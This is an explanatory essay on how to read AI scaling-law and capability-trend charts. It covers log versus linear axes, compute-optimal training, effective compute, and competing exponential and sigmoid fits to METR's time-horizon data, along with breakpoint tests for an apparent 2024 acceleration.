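"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" finds that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −*α*, with *α* about 0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. On a linear compute axis, the curve would drop steeply at the far left and then look flat, with most of the models crowded against the vertical axis. A log axis spreads them out, so a company can train a few small models, draw the line through them and read off the loss a much larger one should reach.

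*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that these laws are mainly used in practice to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives compute as roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The fits from 2020 favoured large models, and companies built them. GPT-3, for example, was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

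Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and four times the training text, so that it used the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The 2020 line had described one way of training models, and dividing the same compute better between size and text produced a lower loss than the line predicted.

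Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can bring the loss to zero. The usual formula now includes a floor, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

L = L∞ + kC^(−α)

When the loss has a floor *L∞*, only the part above the floor makes a straight line on log-log axes. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of 1.69, and their formula implies that the part above it falls roughly as C^(−0.154) when model size and training text are in the best proportion. Halving that part takes about 90 times the compute, not the million times implied by an exponent of 0.05. Both exponents can describe the same models, because when the removable part is a third of the total loss, an exponent of 0.154 on that part looks like 0.05 on the total. But the floor is then two thirds of the total, so no amount of compute could halve the total. The figure of a million therefore overstates the compute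 needed to halve the removable part and wrongly implies that the total can be halved.

### One chart, two readings

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model that works through a long chain of thought before it answers. Two charts plotted its accuracy on AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, against compute on a log axis. The first chart showed compute used for reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model attempts problems and gets rewards for good answers. The second showed compute used to think about each question. In both, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, and OpenAI described the improvement as smooth.

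In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

The philosopher Toby Ord sees the same relationship as a bad sign. In *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for the research group Forethought, he argues that needing exponentially more resources to keep advancing is typical of brute force. GPT-3 was a visible improvement on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much compute as its predecessor. In most fields, people would take such an increase as proof that the approach was failing to scale. Ord told 80,000 Hours in an interview that each halving of the error takes a million times as much compute.

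Altman and Ord agree about the shape of the curve. Suppose a score is 30% for $1, 40% for $10 and 50% for $100. On a log axis, the two gains take up equal widths and the line is straight. On a linear axis from $1 to $100, the first gain takes up 9% of the width and the second 91%. "Steady gains" and "each gain costs ten times more" are both correct but incomplete descriptions.

Descriptions of o1's gains as "steady" often omit the slope. OpenAI printed no numbers on its compute axes, but both charts cover about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more thinking raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, at 15 points per tenfold increase. On a log axis, halving the slope squares the increase in compute needed for the same gain, so 60 points would take 10,000 times the compute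 instead of 100 times. The line for thinking cannot stay straight through another tenfold increase, which would take the score from 80% to 110%.

A straight line on a log axis is also weak evidence of skill. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, a study in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. The study's results rise in much the same way as o1's, as expected if the problems vary widely in difficulty. A problem the model solves once in 100 tries needs about 100 tries. If about as many problems need 10 to 100 tries as need 100 to 1,000, and so on, every tenfold increase in tries solves about the same number of new ones. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the chart isn't enough to confirm this.

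OpenAI reported that o1 averaged 74% on AIME with one answer per problem. A majority vote among 64 answers raised the score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Going from one answer to 1,000 therefore added 19 points, although part of that gain came from a better way of choosing.

People who say "each gain costs ten times more" tend to leave out falling prices and the value of each gain. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If so, a step that costs ten times as much as the current one will cost in a year what the current one costs now, so a constant budget buys one step a year. In the third observation, Altman called the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", without offering any measurement. The disagreement with Ord depends largely on this claim, because paying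 ten times more for each step makes sense only if the step is worth more than ten times as much as the last.

### How much ability a small fall in loss buys

Another reply to Ord is that a small fall in loss may be a large gain in ability. The best evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models on a fixed set of data they had not trained on. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. That is a fall of 16%, while one of Ord's 70-fold jumps in compute, with an exponent of 0.05, would lower loss by 19%.

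Small differences in loss per token compound over a long text. If loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%. Over 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the actual text a probability about three million times higher (e^15). Long solutions to problems also depend on getting many small steps right, although predicting a text is not the same as solving a problem.

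The trouble with crediting the mathematics to the loss is that the model had also been through reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't capture. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also uses internal benchmarks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

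| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, so they are the fairest pair for judging pretraining. Between them, the loss fell by 3% and the AECI rose by 10 points, which supports the reply to Ord. But from GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. Some of the 27 points between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra probably also came from reinforcement learning, and the table can't separate its effect from that of pretraining.

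Scaling laws also didn't let anyone predict what a model with a given loss would be able to do, so a company can forecast its next model's loss quite well and still be surprised by its capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on Pachocki's axis.

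### From a compute axis to a date axis

Suppose that a score *S* really is linear in log compute:

S = a + b log₁₀ C

Here *b* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. If compute starts at *C₀* and grows by a factor *g* every year, then C = C₀g^t after *t* years, and

S = (a + b log₁₀ C₀) + (b log₁₀ g)t.

This is a straight line in time with slope b log₁₀ g. It stays straight only while *g* is constant, that is, while compute grows exponentially.

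If *b*, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, is 10 points, the score rises by 6 points a year when compute quadruples annually and by 3 when it doubles. If compute instead grows by the same amount each year, from 1 unit to 2, 3, 4 and 5, the yearly gains are 3.0, 1.8, 1.2 and 1.0 points. The line plotted against dates flattens even though each tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points. Readers can't tell from a chart with dates whether progress slowed because compute grew more slowly or because additional compute began to yield smaller gains. This matters for forecasts if compute can't keep growing at its past rate.

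*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots OpenAI's losses against release dates and fits two straight segments. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research and a backlog of compute into a few models within months. If so, the loss could have responded to compute and research in the same way throughout, with only the timing of those inputs changing. This explanation fits the long flat stretch in the data, since Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Ord suspects that the shape is partly an artefact of measurement,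 and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Replotting the losses against training compute would help settle this, but AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret.

### What algorithmic progress does to a compute axis

So far the only input has been compute, but researchers also find ways to get more out of it. Chinchilla was one. To put such gains on the same axis, they use effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by an efficiency factor *A*, set to 1 for some reference year. If *A* grows by a factor *h* every year, the slope of the dated line becomes

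b(log₁₀ g + log₁₀ h).

Ho and colleagues, in the paper behind the ECI, estimated *h* at about six, meaning the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year. If *b* stays at 10 points and actual compute quadruples every year, algorithms add 7.8 points a year and compute adds 6.0, for a total of 13.8. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the line plotted against dates would be 56% as steep.

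Plotting these models' scores against actual compute overstates the effect of compute. In three years, compute grows 64-fold and the score rises by about 41 points, so a fitted line rises 23 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Only 10 of those 23 points come from compute, and the rest come from the later models' better algorithms. Anyone who used that line to predict the gain from a tenfold larger training run today would expect more than twice the real gain.

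The distortion becomes extreme if new models improve without using much more compute, because the points then form an almost vertical column. Anthropic's recent models seem to be close to this. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ord puts GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10^25, so these models used less than five times its compute. If algorithmic progress were sixfold a year, three years of it would be worth a factor of 216. On a log axis, that is at least 77% of the combined growth from algorithms and compute.

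Kaplan's "most" may not cover the strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that those two could have used more compute without contradicting the statement. The total includes reinforcement learning but covers only the training of the finished model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments and synthetic training data need so much of it. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress on the chart therefore comes from compute that isn't counted in any single training run.

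The efficiency factor also varies with model size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2, and by a factor of 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency directly by training small models. They paired published training recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from different years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This result doesn't refute the sixfold estimate, because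 their largest runs used 10^19 operations, two million times fewer than GPT-4, and they studied only public methods and pretraining. But it does show how much the answer depends on where you measure. It also suggests that "algorithmic" is a poor name for gains that came mostly from data.

I would be more worried about circularity.

Researchers usually infer the efficiency factor from the scores, so when a model scores above the line, they can attribute the gap to better algorithms and move the model to the right until it fits. A straight line against effective compute is good evidence only if someone has measured efficiency separately, for example by training models with old and new recipes on equal compute, as Patel and Han did.

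### Which axis for which question

Dates suit questions about pace, such as how much the best models improve in a year. They are often the only choice because release dates are public and most compute figures are not, but they can't explain why a trend line changes slope.

Training compute works best as the horizontal axis within one family of models that share a training method, when a company wants to know what a larger run would add. It misleads across several years, and this has legal consequences because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations as a threshold for stricter rules. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, as co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly in December 2026. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

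Effective compute is the better choice for a forecast in which spending and algorithmic efficiency may grow at different rates, if the forecaster gives the two rates separately. A reader who has only their product can't work out what would happen if one of them slowed.

For someone deciding whether to use an AI system, cost per task matters more than dates or compute. Ord's example is the preview version of o3, which drew attention for solving puzzles that a person on the gig-work site Mechanical Turk would solve for less than $5. A chart of the best scores by date omits cost, so it can show progress when a company has only run its model for longer on each task. A fairer chart has cost on a log axis and a separate curve for each model. If the new model's curve is above the old one's at the same cost, the new model is better value. If both models lie on the same curve, the higher score came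 from spending more.

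## Fitting exponential and S-shaped curves to the same points

A forecast depends on the choice of curve as well as the choice of axes. METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons in March 2025. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to an updated set of the same horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that growth had already passed its inflection point. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group measured the distance between a curve and the points.

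### METR's exponential and its rivals

Kwa and colleagues first published their fit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 11 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the points on the log axis. Their estimated doubling time was 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249), close to the 207 days in the later version.

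They gave an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the exact data and method, and Ge and colleagues quote 0.98. R² is the share of the variation in log horizon that the line accounts for. The horizons ran from 2 seconds to 59 minutes, nearly 11 doublings, so almost any steadily rising curve would account for most of the variation. If the points are spread evenly over that range, the line still typically misses by a factor of about 1.5 at an R² of 0.96, and about 1.4 at 0.98. If the trend had begun to flatten in the last doubling, R² would hardly fall.

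METR plotted two alternatives to the exponential, a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola, and judged both fits poor but didn't publish the fit errors. An appendix discusses three more without fitting them: an exponential of an exponential, a logistic curve and a family of random-growth models. Because there were only 11 points and a two-parameter curve already fit them well, METR expected curves with more parameters to overfit, following the noise in the data and forecasting badly.

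The logistic in that appendix describes the horizon itself, not its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the curve's early part looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They reported no fitted sigmoid and no inflection date. Ge and colleagues, however, say that METR fitted a sigmoid in this appendix, found an inflection point far in the future and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. METR's text is closer to Ge and colleagues' own view that the data can't settle the question.

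METR also tested the line once on data not used to fit it. Its early analysis covered models from 2023 onwards and tasks that take people a minute or more. METR then wrote tasks that take a few seconds to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The line for 2023 to 2025 had a doubling time of 191 days and, extended backwards, roughly matched the older models. This is decent evidence that the growth rate was steady in the past, but it can't show whether there is a ceiling, because a sigmoid also grows almost exponentially in its early years.

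### A sigmoid with its inflection point in the past

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their curve is

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where *h* is the horizon in minutes, *d* is the release date and *γ* is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the steepness and the inflection date. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so they concluded that recent models lie on the roughly straight middle part of the S.

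They offer this as a competing hypothesis and call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed.

An inflection point exists only on the linear axis. With the logistic curve written as before, with ceiling *L* and steepness *k*, the proportional growth rate is

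k(1 − h/L).

The S-curve's proportional growth rate falls from the start, so on a log axis the curve bends downwards throughout and has no inflection point. At the inflection date, the horizon *h* is half of its ceiling *L*, and the growth rate is half of its initial value. An inflection date of June 2025 therefore implies that the horizon was by then taking twice as long to double as it had in the early years.

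### Errors in minutes and errors in ratios

METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. When errors are measured in minutes, a curve that misses a 160-minute horizon by 10% is off by 16 minutes, which gives a squared error of 256. A curve that misses a 4-minute horizon by 50% is off by 2 minutes, which gives a squared error of 4. The 10% miss therefore counts 64 times as much as the 50% miss.

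For small misses the general relationship is

(h − ĥ)² ≈ h²(ln h − ln ĥ)²

where *ĥ* is the value on the curve. Fitting in minutes is therefore roughly like fitting on the log scale and giving each model a weight of *h*². By that rule, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at about 160 minutes, has some 23 million times the weight of GPT-2, at 2 seconds. In effect, Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the models of late 2024 and 2025.

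A sigmoid fitted in minutes can be wrong by a large factor for older models. One example has its inflection point at 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 210 minutes (the next part explains that figure), and passes through the 39 minutes that METR measured for OpenAI's o1. It gives the November 2023 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 2 minutes, but METR measured 8.6. For GPT-2 it gives about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too low by a factor of around 20,000. The GPT-2 error barely affects the fit in minutes because it is only two seconds.

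Least squares works best when every point has about the same size of error on the scale used for the fit. METR puts the error in its time horizons at roughly a factor of two in each direction, which is a second or two for GPT-2 and more than an hour for GPT-5. These errors are about the same size on a log scale, so the log scale is the better choice for these data. A fit in minutes would assume that the errors for GPT-2 and GPT-5 are about the same number of minutes.

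A forecaster may reasonably want to give recent models more weight, because the forecast starts from them and the process behind GPT-2 may have little to do with current progress. But the forecaster can do that openly by leaving out the old models and still measuring errors as ratios.

Even among the recent models, the evidence for a bend is slight. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, according to a LessWrong thread by tdko. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 187 minutes by the time GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. That model's measured horizon was about 15% lower, a small gap for measurements that can be off by a factor of two.

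METR's corrections can be as large as that gap. METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values in a fit. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it hardly changes the slope of a line covering 12 doublings. But the same cut to the last few points would substantially lower the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to horizons in minutes.

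### The ceiling

Ge and colleagues published the inflection date of their logistic curve, 6 June, but not its ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from the models released on either side of that date, o3 at 92 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 at about 113. Interpolating between them gives 105 minutes at the inflection point, and doubling that gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

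Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the preprint's data. On METR's original tasks, its horizon was 289 minutes, 38% above the curve's ceiling of 210 minutes. METR discussed that result on 22 January 2026, more than two weeks before the date on the preprint. The result alone doesn't refute the curve, because the ceiling is well inside the estimate's 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

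Opus 4.6's result is much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. In early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at 719 minutes, more than three times the ceiling. Part of the difference comes from the enlarged task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion takes it to about 325 minutes, still less than half of 719. Without the public tasks that helped Opus 4.6 most, its horizon was 431 minutes, still above the raised ceiling.

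The single sigmoid failed within months, as Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The failure applies only to this ceiling and inflection date, since a sigmoid with a ceiling of several hundred hours would have passed the same test.

### The table of errors and the two-part model

Ge and colleagues also tried a model in which progress comes from two technologies. One is the base model, and the other is the reasoning training behind models such as o1. They write the horizon as

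h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

where *b* is base ability, *r* is reasoning ability, and both depend on the release date *d*. For models without reasoning, *r* is zero. They tried three shapes for *b* and *r*: sigmoids, exponentials and splines.

The table gives their mean squared errors, along with the square roots, which show the size of a typical error. The parameter counts include only the trend's parameters, counted from each formula as written.

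| Curve | Parameters | Error minimised in the fit | Mean squared error (minutes²) | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 3 | Horizon in minutes | 27.37 | 5 min |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 6 | Success or failure on tasks | 203.69 | 14 min |
| METR's exponential | 2 | Log horizon | 339.93 | 18 min |
| Two-part model, splines | 14 | Success or failure on tasks | 511.80 | 23 min |
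| Two-part model, exponentials | 6 | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 min |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but it is the only curve fitted by minimising the error measure that the table reports. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they calculated all the errors on the same data they used to fit the curves.

Two pairs of rows show how large the distortion is. The two-part model with exponentials becomes METR's exponential when *γ₂* is close to zero, yet its error in the table is more than eight times as large. Likewise, the two-part model with sigmoids includes the single sigmoid as a special case, yet has seven times its error. A more flexible curve can't fit worse than its own special case when both fits minimise the same error, so these gaps have little to do with whether growth is exponential or S-shaped.

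Fitting METR's exponential to horizons in minutes makes its comparison with the sigmoid fairer. With METR's published horizons, the exponential's mean squared error falls from 340 to roughly 90, and o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max account for about two thirds of the remaining error. The sigmoid's mean squared error is still 70% lower, and its extra parameter doesn't explain the gap. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule for penalising extra parameters, one more parameter is worth having with 15 points if it cuts the mean squared error by more than about 12%. Anyone who accepts errors in minutes should therefore have preferred the sigmoid to the exponential in February 2026, although that choice would soon have proved wrong.

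The comparison among the three two-part models is better, because Ge and colleagues fitted all three to the same task results. The sigmoid version did best. But the table gives only errors in minutes, and the natural score would be how well each version predicts success on tasks, ideally tasks left out of the fit. The spline version has 14 parameters for the trend across 15 AI models.

The preferred version puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues interpret this to mean that gains from scaling base models faded just as reasoning took over. The data support the first date only weakly. The last frontier model in the set without reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every later model shows base ability only in combination with reasoning, with the possible exception of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which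 can run with or without it. A slower rise in one ability combined with a faster rise in the other would therefore produce much the same horizons.

They support the relay with a theorem about the product of *k* sigmoids whose inflection points are a distance *α* apart. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. After the last, it levels off. In between, at time *x*, it is approximately

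exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

The logarithm of this expression has slope *k* − *x*/*α*, which falls steadily from *k* to zero, so the product keeps growing between the inflection points, but more and more slowly. A product of sigmoids can only bend downwards on a log axis, because each sigmoid does. Successive technologies in this theorem can delay a plateau but can't speed growth up, so the theorem doesn't explain why horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because the 1 in the bracket lets reasoning add almost nothing at first and then multiply the horizon as it improves.

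Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence against the two-part model than against the single sigmoid, because the two-part model's projection stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Both the two-part model and METR's exponential still gave far too short a horizon for early 2026. Doubling every seven months from o3's 92 minutes gives about 240 minutes for the month Opus 4.6 came out.

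The remaining claim is that progress will level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning comes along. Ge and colleagues say that the data can't be used to predict whether one will, and leave the question to experts in the field. METR can't easily check the later part of the curve either, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

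A logistic curve and the exponential that matches its early growth are

L / (1 + e^(k(t₀ − t))) and L · e^(k(t − t₀)).

Dividing the sigmoid by the exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), which equals 1 − h/L, where h is the sigmoid's value and L is its ceiling. The sigmoid therefore falls below the exponential by the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at 50%.

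If the best model has a horizon of 2 hours and the S-curve's ceiling is 20 hours, the matching exponential would be at 2 hours 13 minutes. With a ceiling of 200 hours, it would be at 2 hours 1 minute. A tenfold difference in the ceiling therefore changes the gap by only 12 minutes, while METR's measurement could be off by an hour or more. Averaging over many models removes only part of this error, because METR's errors are partly shared between models. Fitting a slightly different growth rate can also hide part of the gap.

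In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on artificial data generated from logistic curves to measure the errors in the estimated ceiling, steepness and midpoint. They varied how much of the curve the data covered and how precise each point was. Their rule of thumb for the likely error applies only when the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

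METR's horizons fall far short of the second requirement. The first is hard to check, because you need to know the ceiling to know whether you have seen half the curve. In Ge and colleagues' fit, the last model is at about three quarters of the fitted ceiling, which would meet the requirement if that ceiling were right. But judging by Opus 4.6's horizon, the last model had reached less than half of any possible ceiling.

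A sigmoid fits growth better when something outside the data sets a ceiling. In an epidemic, the number of people who can catch the disease limits the total number of cases. No comparable limit is known for the time horizon, which could in principle become infinite if an AI system could do tasks of any length.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* comes to a similar conclusion with a different setup. It fits four trends to the models' estimated abilities: a straight line (two parameters), a quadratic (three), a power law (three) and a curve with a ceiling (four). Their forecasts differ a great deal, but the data hardly favour any of them, so the choice depends mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

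### How to compare the curves fairly

The first step is to state which scale the fit measures errors on, and why. Measurement errors in METR's time horizons are multiplicative, which suggests using the log scale. Anyone who needs forecasts in minutes can convert them afterwards.

The next step is to fit every candidate curve on that scale, using the same AI models, and report how many parameters each curve has. For a sigmoid, the results should include a range for the ceiling as well as the best value. If ceilings of 5 hours and 500 hours fit almost equally well, the estimated inflection date is too uncertain to be of much use.

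The last step is to keep the fitted curves fixed and score them on later models, as Epoch AI did with eight candidate curves. The table does this roughly for the two Claude models. The sigmoid is the reconstruction used above, and both exponentials start from o3's 92 minutes. The four-month doubling time is the possible acceleration that METR reported in 2025. The last row reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 719 minutes to about 460, to allow for the enlarged task suite.

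| Curve | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 210 minutes | 170 min | 180 min |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 190 min | 240 min |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 330 min | 490 min |
| METR's measurement, original-suite equivalent | 289 min | about 460 min |

The sigmoid was too low by a factor of 1.7 for the first model and 2.6 for the second. METR's long-run trend, the seven-month exponential, was only a little closer, too low by factors of 1.5 and 1.9. The steeper four-month exponential came closest, within 15% both times. Two models from one company are a small test, though, and the error on each horizon is large.

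## Testing for a change of slope: the 2024 acceleration

The four-month exponential did best on the two Claude models because it includes a speed-up in 2024. Kwa and colleagues had found hints of this in early 2025. Their line for models released from 2024 onwards was steeper than the long-run line, and OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). But the steeper line was fitted to only seven models, so they warned that the difference might be noise and recommended a formal test for a change of slope. Others have since run such tests on several measures, and most found a bend in 2024, though its cause is still disputed.

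### Fitting a line that can bend

The usual test compares a straight line, y = a + bt, with a line that may change slope once:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − T)

Here *T* is the breakpoint. Before *T* the last term is zero and the slope is *b*. After *T* the slope is *b* + *c*. The two segments meet at *T*, so the line has no jump. A computer tries many dates for *T*, fits the other three parameters by least squares each time, and keeps the date with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared errors.

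As the more flexible curve, the bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, so a fair comparison has to penalise its two extra parameters. Two common criteria do this, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) mentioned earlier and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For *n* points and *k* parameters they are, up to a constant,

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

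and lower is better. Both count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which is lenient when a computer has picked the best of thousands of dates.

Suppose that the best scores on some test, taken every six months, are 101, 104, 111, 114, 121, 124, 131 and 141. The first seven alternate between 1 point above and 1 point below a trend of 5 points per step. The eighth is 6 points above that trend, perhaps because the test happened to suit the model that achieved it. The best-fitting straight line rises 5.5 points per step and has an RSS of 26.9. The best-fitting bent line rises 4.8 points per step until shortly before the seventh score and 10 points per step after that, with an RSS of 5.5. The AIC falls from 13.7 to 5.0 and the BIC from 13.9 to 5.3, so one high score is enough to make both criteria favour a line whose slope roughly doubles.

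A version of the AIC corrected for small samples penalises extra parameters more heavily, and here it favours the single line by 15 points. The better remedy is to wait for data not used in the fit. For the ninth score, the single line forecasts 143 and the bent line forecasts 151. A score of 141, back on the old trend, would put the single line off by 2 and the bent line off by 10, while a score of 151 would indicate that the bend was real.

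### A breakpoint in April 2024

Ho and colleagues fitted a bent line to the capability scores behind the ECI. The best-fitting breakpoint was in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for declaring an acceleration. They had also tested their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, where it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

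Their detector compared only the two slopes and had no penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* added such a penalty. It used the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025, and tried 5,000 possible breakpoints. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The AIC fell from 48.8 for the straight line to 43.6 for the bent one, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Across 2,000 resampled datasets, the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% and the lower BIC in about 80%.

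This is decent evidence for a bend, but weaker than the AIC gap of 5.2 suggests. That gap is smaller than the one in the invented example, though it comes from twice as many points. The small-sample correction reduces the gap to 1.6, which still favours a bend, but only by odds of about two to one.

The size of the bend also depends on where the data start. The frontier rose by 14.6 points in the first three months of the series, from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and by only 8 points in the next two years. A series that began with GPT-3.5 would have a much lower early slope and so a sharper bend. These early models' scores are very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 82 to 110 for Gopher.

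The date of the breakpoint is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval ends just before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024. This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause of the acceleration, because the fitted line can change slope but cannot jump. If the data contain a sudden jump, the line has to start climbing before it, which makes the estimated breakpoint earlier. A proper test of this explanation needs a curve that allows a jump.

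### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI ran that test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, the newer version of the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

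It fitted eight curves to each. In the table, *y* is the measure and *t* is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Equation or rule | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a jump allowed between them |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line or a line with one breakpoint, whichever has the lower BIC | Changes once at most |
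| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal amounts |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

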